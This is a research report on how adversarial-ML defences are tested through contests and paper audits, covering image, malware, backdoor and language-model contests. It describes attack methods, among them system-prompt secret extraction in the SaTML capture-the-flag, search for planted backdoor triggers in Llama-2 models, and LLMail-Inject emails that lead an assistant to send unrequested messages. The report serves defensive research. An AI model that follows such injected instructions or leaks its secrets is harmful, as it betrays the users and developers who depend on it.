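None of these studies shows what share of published defences fail, because the testers chose which ones to attack. Carlini examined Sabre after seeing impossible results in the paper. Nasr and colleagues picked twelve defences to cover a range of techniques. If there were 200 published defences for language models, breaking those twelve would prove only that at least 6% fail.

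To build AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and found 1,652 that seemed to be about defences against adversarial examples. They narrowed these to 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other, then tried to run the code. Only 46 worked after a few hours' effort. The others failed mostly because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions.

Even this sample is unrepresentative, because Carlini and colleagues left out most of the many variants of adversarial training. They reasoned that an attack on one would probably work on the others. Adversarial training has best survived earlier tests, so leaving out its variants probably makes published defences look weaker as a group. They also warn that an agent's success doesn't prove that a defence is broken, since they simplified some defences and may have chosen poor settings for others.

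Publication adds another bias. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so papers tend to report breaking eight or more at once through a new weakness. Someone who spends a month attacking one defence and fails presumably has even less to publish. A bad defence that reviewers rejected may never get a repeat test, so their successes are just as hard to see.

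Someone could measure a failure rate by repeating the 2018 study of ICLR defences for a recent year of NeurIPS or the Symposium on Security and Privacy. In early 2025, an agent's attempt to break one image defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so the main expense would be paying experts to get old code running and examine every defence the agent failed to break.

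## Contests on images, malware and training data

Developers who attack their own defence can stop as soon as it survives. In a contest, other people write the attacks and are rewarded if they succeed. Every entrant works under the same threat model, and the scores are public. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) argues that a contest simulates real security much better than a developer's own test does, though it is less conclusive than a mathematical proof. How much a high score shows still depends on the contest's rules, which organisers had to change several times.

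### Attackers who could not see the defence

Google Brain ran a contest for the NIPS conference in 2017. Teams submitted programs in three tracks: defences, attacks meant to cause any wrong label, and attacks meant to cause a chosen one. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 photographs that no entrant had seen and gave the altered images to every defence. They chose a random limit, between 4/255 and 16/255, on how much an attack could change any pixel. A defence earned a point for each correct answer, and an attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence.

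The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong label and 65 meant to cause a particular one. By comparison, the AISec workshop received 36 papers that year. The organisers ranked the defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks.

| Place | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
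| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The last column matters more for security, since a real attacker can choose which attack to use. Moraes would have won on that measure, but the organisers calculated it only after the contest. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the paper on the baseline defence, also notes how low the winner's accuracy fell under some attacks.

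Attackers could not query the defences. They had to prepare images on models of their own and hope that these would fool other models too. PGD is not very good at this because it follows every turn of the gradient on the attacker's model, including turns that other models don't share. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University that won all three tracks, improved on it by adding momentum:

$$g_{i+1}=\mu g_i+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y)\|_1},\qquad x_{i+1}=x_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{i+1})$$

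Here $g_i$ is a running total of earlier gradients, each scaled to the same overall size, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep. The team used $\mu=1$, which keeps all of it. If the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, then 2, then −1, the total is still 4 and the attack keeps brightening the pixel, whereas PGD would start darkening it. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the team ran this attack on eight models at once and fooled the defences 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the fast gradient sign method.

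The team's winning defence was a network that removes noise from an image before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the team trained it on images from 14 kinds of attack. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD through the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% with a perturbation limit of only 4/255. The runner-up used random resizing, a defence whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues also reduced to 0%.

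Both defences were published at leading conferences, so neither the contest nor the reviewers had exposed the problem. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper from a follow-on contest, still describes both as resistant to attacks prepared on other models, the only kind of resistance tested under the 2017 rules.

### Attackers who could ask questions

Some organisers of the next contest, held at NeurIPS 2018, had worked on earlier ones, and they wanted attackers to be able to adapt. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that stopping attacks prepared without knowledge of the target model is much easier than stopping attacks designed for a particular model. In the contest, an attack could query a defence up to 1,000 times per image but received only the predicted label, with no gradient or confidence score.

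They also dropped the fixed limit on changes. Attackers looked for the smallest change that produced a wrong label, and a defence $m$ scored

$$\operatorname{median}_{s}\;\min_{a\in A_5}\;\|\hat s_a-s\|_2$$

where $s$ is an original image, $\hat s_a$ is the altered version that attack $a$ found, and $A_5$ is the set of the five best attacks. A higher score means that attackers had to change the images more. Because the rule takes the best attack on each image, a defence could no longer hide one bad result behind many good ones. The median has its own weakness, however. A defence could fail on 49% of images after an invisible change and still score well if the other 51% were hard to attack.

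Letting attackers query the defences takes a lot of computation. With 100 attacks, 100 defences, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, the organisers would have had to process two billion queries, which could take 925 days on one graphics processor. They instead tested every attack against every defence on ten images, dropped the weaker half, tested the rest on twenty, and so on, which reduced the time to at most 82 days.

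Defences had to return the same output each time they were given the same image, and could not store earlier images. The organisers wanted to stop defences from storing the originals and recognising them later. But the rules also excluded random resizing, which had come second the year before. A company protecting a real service might use both randomness and stored images.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, report that the defence track had 352 participants and the two attack tracks had 96 and 63. A team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won with a new form of adversarial training:

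$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term trains the model to answer correctly on original images, the second trains it to give the same answer on an altered copy, and $\lambda$ balances the two. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that attackers had to make changes 11.41% larger to fool its model than to fool the runner-up.

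After the contest, the organisers attacked the three best defences with full access to them. The defences still did somewhat better than the baselines, though by much less than under the contest's rules. That is a better result than in 2017, when the winning defence proved to have no protection against such an attacker.

Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who came second in targeted attacks, used smooth noise because they expected it to survive the denoisers and random changes that had done well in the previous contest, in 2017. According to their paper, *Guessing Smart* (2018), they later learned that most of the winning models used adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent".

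### Malware that still has to run

Hyrum Anderson, who co-founded CAMLIS, started a malware contest in 2019 with the testing company MRG Effitas. Entrants received 50 malicious Windows programs and full details of three detectors, all trained on EMBER data. They earned a point for each program they got past each detector, up to 150, provided the program still worked. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* explains that this is harder than altering images, which remain valid when a pixel changes, because changing one byte can break a program.

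MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered and 11 got past at least one detector. William Fleshman was the first to reach 150 points, and another entrant matched him hours later. Successful entrants appended data, added sections copied from harmless programs, or packed the malware (wrapped it in a program that unpacks it when it runs).

A perfect score is weak evidence about commercial products. The organisers had set thresholds at which the detectors caught all 50 programs at the start, so the two neural networks flagged more than half of all harmless files. Elastic warned that none of the detectors was fit for real use.

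For 2020 the organisers added a track for defences. To qualify, a detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Attackers now saw only the verdicts of two of the three detectors and knew nothing else about them. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe the defence that won:

| Detector | Share of working attack files that got past it |
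|---|---|
| PEberus (Technical University of Braunschweig) | 23% |
| needforspeed (Federal University of Paraná, Brazil) | 58% |
| Organisers' EMBER baseline | 94% |

PEberus flags a file if any of its parts classifies the file as malicious. One part counts only evidence of malware, so an attacker can't lower a file's score by adding harmless content. Another keeps a record of files already judged malicious and flags close copies, a method the 2018 image contest would have forbidden.

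The 23% figure is for all the attackers' files combined. The Brazilian team got all 50 programs past PEberus by encrypting the malicious code and hiding it inside another program. As in the 2017 contest, the winning defence did well on average but failed against the best attacker.

Quiring and colleagues noticed that most attackers relied on general knowledge of malware and hardly targeted the machine learning itself. One entrant used an automated search to choose which harmless content to add, a method much closer to those in published research, but got nothing past PEberus. This is good evidence that researchers and practitioners were concerned with different attacks, although only five people or teams got past any detector.

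The scores could be wrong. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), the organisers first declared Ryan Reeves the winning attacker. They then found that for the last five days their system had accepted programs that crashed, and moved the Brazilian team to first place. That team had an advantage because it had built one of the three detectors under attack.

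CUJO AI checked ten of the winning files with VirusTotal's antivirus products. On average, 79% of the products had detected the original malware and 62% detected the winners' versions. When the organisers put the originals into self-extracting archives with WinRAR, a common compression program, detection fell to 53%. The sample was small, but archiving evidently evaded real products better than the contest's best attack did.

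### Networks with planted triggers

In the detection track of the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, entrants had to work out which image classifiers contained a backdoor. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), the organisers released 250 labelled networks for practice for each of four image collections, half with a backdoor, and kept the labels of the test networks secret. In other tracks, entrants had to plant backdoors or analyse them. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports that at most 18 teams took part in the detection track.

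An entrant can treat the task as an ordinary classification problem, with a network's weights as the input and "clean" or "backdoored" as the label. This is easier because all the networks for one image collection have the same design and come from the same organisers. A company that downloads a single model from a stranger doesn't have 250 labelled examples to compare it with, so a detector that does very well in the contest could be useless to the company.

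The organisers of TrojAI, a US government programme with a similar public leaderboard, tested how far the submitted detectors had become specialised to the contest, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). They also tested the detectors on "natural trojans", weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them.

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. Entrants were given a model with 1,000 planted triggers, along with the text each trigger should produce, and had to find the triggers. The organisers measured recall, meaning how closely the guesses resembled the planted triggers, and how often the guesses produced the right text.

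If the planted trigger were "blue lantern at noon", an entrant might instead find a nonsense string that makes the model produce the same text. This string would succeed on the second measure but score almost nothing for recall. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 on the second measure and only 0.167 on recall. Random guessing gives a recall of about 0.14, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), because short phrases often share some words by chance.

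Judging by the recall figures, entrants had hardly learned to find planted triggers. If the organisers had published only the second figure, people might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. But finding an input that produces a given text doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model, since attackers can often do the same with a clean one.

### Who was in the training data

Microsoft researchers held MICO, a membership inference contest, with the first SaTML in 2023. Entrants received trained models and lists of records, and rated how likely each record was to have been in the training data. MICO and a later SaTML contest, MIDST, both scored attacks by how many training records they identified while wrongly flagging few others.

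A hypothetical example shows the reason for this rule. Two attacks each classify 1,000 records, half of which are in the training data.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Non-members flagged | 200 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 59.5% |
| Members found with 50 false alarms | 75 (15%) | 136 (27%) |

Attack A does slightly better than chance on every record and has the higher average accuracy. Attack B does no better than chance on most records, but it is right about 95% of those it flags as members, which is much worse for those people's privacy. To compare the two fairly, the organisers allow each attack the same number of false alarms, here 50, or 10% of the non-members. Attack A must then flag only its highest-confidence records, and finds 75 members. Attack B has 45 false alarms left, so it flags some of the remaining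 records at random and finds about 36 more members.

A false alarm rate of 10% is still high for many real attacks. If attack B checked 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, it would find 27 of them and wrongly flag 990 people who were not. An attacker who wanted to expose particular people would need a much lower rate.

Entrants in MIDST, a contest at SaTML 2025, attacked models that generate synthetic tables, which organisations might share in place of real customer data. The four tracks covered models of single tables and of several linked tables, each with either full or black-box access. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) reports that a team called Tartan Federer won all four. The team identified 25% and 23% of training-set members in the two black-box tracks, where random guessing would identify 10%.

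The organisers report that, with full access, the team scored 46% on single tables and 35% on linked ones. The team's own paper, *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), gives 36% and 45%, so one of the two reports has probably swapped the tracks. In both reports, the attacks did much better with full access. The other entries for linked tables with full access were not significantly better than guessing, which could mean that the task was hard or that few people tried it seriously.

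### Fixing the contests

Organisers have found good ways to stop entrants from tuning programs to the test data. Kurakin and colleagues took or collected images that had never been in a public dataset, and kept most of them secret. In 2018, the organisers used different secret images in each evaluation round and limited entrants to five submissions a day per track. But entrants can still learn the organisers' habits, such as how they make a backdoor, even if the test networks are secret.

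After a contest ends, someone who thinks of a better attack on a defence has no prize to win and may not bother to try it. Before the 2018 contest, its organisers had started the Robust Vision Benchmark, which had no closing date and tested models against a growing set of attacks. They also required the contest's finalists to publish their code. Athalye and Carlini could test the 2017 winner quickly because its developers had published their code.

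Organisers also need enough entrants for scores to be meaningful. Only two teams entered valid defences in the 2020 malware contest. CUJO AI thought the organisers were lucky to get even two, since entrants had to submit a working detector of the kind companies sell. By contrast, anyone with a graphics processor could adapt a public image classifier for the 2017 contest.

### The winners

The chapter by Kurakin and colleagues lists 20 members of top teams. Eleven worked or studied at universities, eight worked for companies such as Sony and Snap, and one, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, was an "Independent Scholar". Competing as "erko", he came fourth among the defences with a filter that smooths each image and public models that others had trained. In 2018, four of the 15 people who described the best entries were at the company Petuum. These figures leave out everybody who placed lower, but people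 outside universities could clearly do well.

Some entries in the image contests became academic papers, and competing earned Berdibekov co-authorship of a published chapter. Malware entrants more often wrote blog posts. The Brazilian team published a workshop paper after the 2019 contest but first described its 2020 entry on a blog. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* describes how the company's chief product officer provisionally scored 133 points in 2019. Those posts would not meet SaTML's requirements for volunteer reviewers.

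One practitioner did become prominent in the field. Wunderwuzzi, the attacker who placed second in 2020, got some malware past the detectors by adding digital signatures he had made himself, and described this on Embrace the Red, Johann Rehberger's website. Rehberger kept publishing attacks on AI products in the years before his Stanford keynote, so the contest result alone doesn't explain the invitation.

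People who ran the contests or led established laboratories were more likely to become influential. Carlini and eight colleagues wrote the 2019 testing guide, and five of the nine had organised one of the two NeurIPS image contests. One of the five, Papernot, was SaTML's first co-chair. Konrad Rieck, whose group built PEberus, co-chaired SaTML's programme in 2026, but he was already a professor when his team won.

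## Contests on language models

Entrants in the earlier contests had to train a classifier or rewrite a Windows program. Attacking a chatbot only requires typing, so contests on language models can attract people who have never trained a model. SaTML has hosted several since 2024, and in two of them the organisers published every attempted attack, successful or not.

### Keeping a secret

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest they ran for the Toronto meeting. Capture-the-flag is a traditional hacking exercise in which people try to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. In this contest, the flag was a random six-character secret in a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before users talk to it.

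Each of the 163 registered teams received $20 in credits for queries and could defend, attack or do both. A defence protected either GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 and could have three parts, each at most 512 characters. A team could add instructions to the system prompt, write a program to edit the chatbot's replies, and have a language model edit them too. The organisers checked that the defended models could still answer ordinary test questions. Of the 72 defences that 39 teams submitted, 44 qualified for the attack phase.

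Attackers saw only the final replies, without the instructions or the filters. They could first practise on every defence as much as they liked, using random secrets. To score, they had to extract a fixed secret, with ten guesses per defence and a penalty for each chat they opened. A team's score for breaking a defence was

$$\big(\max(0,\,1050-50c)+b\big)\times 0.85^{\,n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of scored chats the team opened with that defence, $b$ is a bonus of 200, 100 or 50 points for the first three teams to find the secret, and $n$ is the number of teams that have found it so far.

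Suppose team A breaks a defence in three chats, and team B comes second and needs five. Before the final multiplication, A has 1,050 − 150 + 200 = 1,100 points and B has 900. Because two teams have succeeded, the multiplication reduces these totals to 795 and 650. If eight more teams succeed, A's total falls to 217. For the first 96 hours (36 for defences on GPT-3.5), the organisers used a bonus that shrank gradually, so that teams in other time zones would lose little by starting late. If B had succeeded seven and a half hours into that period, it would have scored about 710 instead of 650.

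Attackers broke all 44 defences. They opened 137,063 chats and found the secret in 4% of them, and 35 of the 65 attacking teams found at least one secret.

All three winning defence teams put fake secrets in the prompt as decoys. Attackers noticed that the same fakes kept appearing and told the model to ignore them. Filters that removed the secret from replies failed when attackers asked for it in a different form. Some filters helped attackers, because the model replied differently when its answer contained the real secret. An attacker could use this difference to test a possible secret without using one of their ten guesses.

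Six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following a defender's instructions. According to one winning team, GPT-3.5 was also better at following an attacker's complicated instructions for disguising the secret.

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that filtering is likely to fail even when the defender knows exactly which short string to protect, and that filtering something as vague as misinformation would be harder still. They also recommended testing whole conversations. About 32% of successful chats had more than one message from the attacker, compared with 18% of unsuccessful ones.

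The result is weaker evidence about whether a company can keep a secret, because the rules ruled out the obvious defence of storing the secret where the model could not read it.

### Searching for planted triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes another contest at the same meeting. The organisers trained five copies of a small Llama-2 model to refuse harmful requests, but tampered with a quarter of the training examples so that each model would answer any harmful request ending with a particular secret string. Entrants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible.

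A separate model rated how safe the answers were, and the organisers added up the average ratings for the five models. Lower totals mean more harmful answers.

| Strings used | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

Mitka found one of the five triggers exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. The top two entries relied on comparing the five models. Training on a trigger changes how a model represents the tokens in it, so the representations of those tokens differ most between that model and the others. As in the 2022 trojan contest, entrants had an advantage that a company with a single suspicious model would lack.

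TML found a string for one model that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. Strings other than the planted ones had also worked in the 2023 trojan contest.

The organisers received only 12 valid entries. They had let teams test their strings a month early with no effect on the final result, but this drew three submissions, two of them invalid. Rando and colleagues questioned whether security contests are worth the work, since organisers get little in return and the findings may not advance research much.

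### Attacks on an email assistant

The contest for the next SaTML was about indirect prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that summarises a user's emails and can also send new ones. Entrants wrote one email to the user, to get the assistant to read it and send a message the user had not asked for. In the most complex of the four levels, that message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the inbox.

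The organisers combined the four levels with five defence settings and two models, making 40 tasks. They told attackers how each defence worked but did not reveal the exact system prompt. Attackers could not read the assistant's reply, but after each attempt they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had caught it, and whether the assistant had sent a message with the right content to the right address. As in the capture-the-flag, a task lost 15% of its value each time another team solved it, but failed attempts carried no penalty.

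The first phase lasted eight weeks and received 370,724 submissions. About 24,400 made the assistant send the exact message required, and detectors caught 21,400 of these. The remaining 3,000 or so, under 1% of all submissions, succeeded completely.

That percentage overstates how well the defences worked. If every team tries 200 emails and succeeds with one, only 0.5% of the emails work, even though every team has broken the defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of teams that eventually solved a task they had attempted. The second column of the table is for the most complex level with GPT-4o-mini, and the third is an average over all levels and both models.

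| Defence | Teams that got past it | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the email's text | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting (marking emails as data) | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker (checks the model's internal state for a change of task) | 44% | 159 |
| A language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of these together | 17% | – |

The organisers later reran the defences on every first-phase email that had triggered the sending tool, and the judge detected 99.4% of these emails. During the contest, however, about a third of the teams got past the judge.

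For a second phase of five weeks, the organisers improved the detectors, added instructions to the system prompt and blocked paraphrases of earlier successful attacks. Nobody got past the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers made all the changes at once, the results don't show which helped most.

Combining defences also produces false alarms. At the contest's original settings, the combined detectors flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary work emails from the company Enron. At that rate, someone who receives 50 emails a day would have about five flagged by mistake.

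### The contests of 2026

SaTML's *Competitions* lists four contests for the 2026 meeting in Munich. One, for the European Space Agency, had two parts, Trojan Horse Hunt and Impostor Hunt. In Trojan Horse Hunt, entrants reconstructed triggers planted in models that forecast spacecraft measurements. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) argues that trigger reconstruction was neglected in the 2022 trojan contest, probably because the other tracks were easier. In Impostor Hunt, entrants had to distinguish texts by normal language models from texts by tampered ones. According to MCML's *Emil Partow Takes Second Place in ESA Kaggle Competition* (2025), the runner-up was a junior member of the German research centre.

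In the Anti-BAD Challenge, entrants had to stop backdoors from working in language models. According to the contest's *Starter Kit*, they received three backdoored models per task, but no training data and no clean copy. The organisers' baseline averaged the weights of the three models, which could weaken a backdoor if the other two models did not share it.

The final ranking of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) lists nine teams, six of which beat the baseline score of 81.2. The winner, AIST_ICT, scored 91.0, higher than the 87.5 for models that had never had a backdoor. This is possible because the score combines resistance to the backdoor with performance on ordinary inputs. Entrants submitted answers instead of repaired models, so a high score alone does not prove that a team removed a backdoor. The challenge's *Competition Rules* required the top three teams to submit their code and a report,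 so the organisers can check how they got their results.

The third contest was Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), a capture-the-flag for AI agents. Entrants wrote agents that exploit publicly known flaws in software, including software for building other agents. An agent had 15 minutes and $10 in model credits per task. The organisers published ten tasks in advance and kept ten secret. The contest page gives scores for the published tasks and for all 20, so readers can calculate the score on the secret ones.

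| Final place and team | Published tasks | All tasks | Secret tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CyberForge | 4.8 | 4.35 | 3.9 |
| 2. Lyraix AI | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3. DeoGaze | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 4. SafeAI | 3.8 | 3.65 | 3.5 |
| 5. Hestia | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Lyraix AI would have won if only the secret tasks had counted. DeoGaze did best on the published tasks but much worse on the secret ones, which suggests that its agent was fitted too closely to the examples. There were only ten secret tasks, though, so some of the difference could be luck.

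The fourth contest, PET ARENA, was about extracting private information from databases and did not involve language models.

NeurIPS hosted the trojan contest on language models in 2023, but its latest programme has no contest as close to security. NeurIPS (2026) announced 16 contests, none with security, attacks or prompt injection in its title. The closest are about steering models, interpreting them and predicting the results of AI evaluations. Some of the contests may still include attacks, but researchers who work on prompt injection will find more that is clearly relevant to their work at SaTML.

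### Reusing the attacks

Organisers were among the first to reuse the data. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, they blocked paraphrases of successful first-phase attacks and rewrote the judge's instructions using emails that had evaded it.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on models that entrants had never targeted. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. They worked 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, whose developers had reported attack success rates below 5% on earlier benchmarks. In the repeat tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks designed for Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time. The tasks differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that replayed attacks are a harder test than fixed templates and a much easier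 one than an attacker who adapts.

The attacks also transferred to other tasks. When a coding agent read the user's emails from a data file, 37% of the attacks worked on GPT-4o. When a language model rewrote attacks to make an assistant delete calendar entries, 45% worked. The organisers also had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 types and write 500 new attacks based on those types. Ninety of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2, and the organisers did not try to improve the ones that failed.

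Both datasets are useful for training defences, but like any fixed set of attacks, they are a poor test of a defence trained on them. Holding out a random part of the data for testing does not solve this, because entrants reused their own work and the test set would contain many near-copies of the training data. The 137,063 chats from the capture-the-flag begin with only 40,878 different messages, and many of those are variations on a common opening. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the data by team and phase, which reduces the problem but does not show how a defence would handle attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

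The organisers released both datasets under the MIT licence, so anyone may train on them. Unless a developer discloses a model's training data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a good score comes from robustness or from training on these datasets. A bad score is still informative, because a model that fails against attacks published years earlier is weak.

### Academic contests and company challenges

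The backdoor search at SaTML offered $7,000 in prizes. In late 2025, Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* offered $100,000 in cash and prizes for using coding agents to break into computer networks. The larger sum would give professional hackers a reason to choose it over the SaTML contest. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Academic organisers emphasise publishing what they collect more. For the capture-the-flag competition, they released both the defences and the chats. Entrants had to accept that their chats could be used for research and might become public.

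Most of LLMail-Inject's core organisers worked at Microsoft. The contest's terms gave the company a permanent right to use entries for any purpose, including marketing, with no payment beyond the prizes. In return, researchers got all 461,640 submissions, the contest's code and every defence except Microsoft's commercial text classifier, for which Microsoft published only the verdicts. Other researchers can therefore check the reported figures but can't run new attacks against the same set of defences.

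Companies differ in how much contest data they release. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the security company Lakera had kept most of the data from its popular game Gandalf private. Abdelnabi and colleagues list 279,000 attacks from a later version as public. They also describe a public contest on AI agents that received 1.8 million attempts, about 60,000 of them successful, and released none. A company that sells or runs a model has a good reason to pay for attacks and keep them private while it fixes the weaknesses, but outsiders then cannot check how serious those weaknesses were.

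### Who entered

The 2024 capture-the-flag contest had 163 registered teams, in a year when SaTML published 34 papers, according to Wyllie. LLMail-Inject had 839 participants. These contests reached more people than the paper track, but registering takes little effort and the totals do not show the entrants' occupations. The winners, whom the organisers made co-authors of their reports, give a better idea of who took part.

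The paper appears to credit 14 winners of the capture-the-flag contest. Ten worked at ETH Zurich, the research centre CISPA or Microsoft, where the organisers also worked. They may simply have heard about it first. Two of the Microsoft winners, Ahmed Salem and Giovanni Cherubin, helped organise LLMail-Inject the following year.

The prize-winners in the backdoor search included Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko, who had built RobustBench and were already working in the field. The second- and third-placed teams had grants of about 100 hours of computing time on one powerful processor, and the organisers say neither team could have entered without one. All five teams that applied for a grant, mostly Bachelor students, received one. All three winning teams attended the conference.

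LLMail-Inject provides the best evidence that these contests drew a different group of participants. Of the 16 co-authors whom the paper seems to credit with winning attacks, six worked at the security company Trend Micro, five at RainaResearch and four at the South Korean security company SK Shieldus. Only two of the 16 listed a university. Writing a persuasive email doesn't require gradients or a graphics processor, and these people were presumably used to thinking like attackers.

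Security professionals may never have tried to publish at an academic venue, since their employers pay them for other work, so paper review may not be what kept them out. The contest gave them co-authorship for work they could do in their spare time. Such co-authorship can have academic value, since the report on the capture-the-flag appeared in the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks.

Some of the 2026 contests were harder to enter. The Berkeley contest required working agent software. PET ARENA was for people based in the EU, according to OpenUK's *PET ARENA CTF Competition*. Its co-host, TikTok, asked applicants for a portfolio if they had one.

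## Audits of what the venues published

In an audit, researchers read many papers against one checklist and count the faults that reviewers let through. This can show how common faults are, which retesting a single defence cannot. Four teams have audited machine learning papers from the leading security conferences: CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) looks for ten common mistakes in papers that apply machine learning to security. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports attempts to run the code from published papers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares the attacks in published papers with those that companies see. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse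 and colleagues, 2025) looks for nine mistakes in security research on language models.

| Audit | Papers | Years covered | Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arp and colleagues | 30 | About 2010–2020 | The four above |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 744 | 2013–2022 | The four above |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 88 | 2019–2021 | The four above |
| Evertz and colleagues | 72 | 2023–2024 | The four above and four on software engineering |

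Arp and colleagues chose their 30 papers to cover a range of topics, so the sample is not random. The other teams tried to include every paper that met their criteria.

### Mistakes in the data and the scores

Arp and colleagues had two people review each paper separately and resolve disagreements with a third. They found at least three of the ten mistakes in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent what the system would encounter in use. In 73%, the model had learned from information it would not have in practice, such as malware that appeared after the test files. The papers mentioned only 22% of the mistakes found.

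More than half of the papers also had an unsuitable threat model, usually because the authors had not considered attacks on the detector itself. This is surprising because reviewers at security conferences are supposed to ask about attackers.

One of the ten mistakes is the base rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 events on a company's network is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Among 100,000 events there are 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless events. The detector raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

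$$\frac{0.99\times 0.001}{0.99\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999}\approx 0.09$$

An analyst would have to check about eleven alarms to find one attack. Catching every attack would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. If the developers had tested the same detector on data that were half attacks, 99% of its alarms would have been correct, and a reviewer who saw only that figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

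Arp and colleagues found this fallacy throughout 10% of the papers. In their survey of the papers' authors, 77% of respondents thought it was frequent in security papers. The calculation needed to avoid it takes one line, but only 46% thought it was easy to avoid.

A model can also score well by learning the wrong thing. Researchers who study Android malware often take apps from AndroZoo, a collection of over 11 million. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. If researchers pick harmless and malicious apps without checking their origin, most of the harmless apps will come from one source and most of the malicious ones from another, so a model can separate the two groups by recognising the store.

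Arp and colleagues measured the effect by training two published types of detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps. The malicious apps came from Chinese stores in one version and from Google Play in the other.

| Detector | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Malware caught | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
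| OPSEQS | Malware caught | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |

When the harmless and malicious apps came from different stores, the web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When they came from the same store, DREBIN missed 154 of every 1,000 malicious apps instead of 36, but its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. Ten of every eleven apps were harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would have been 91% accurate.

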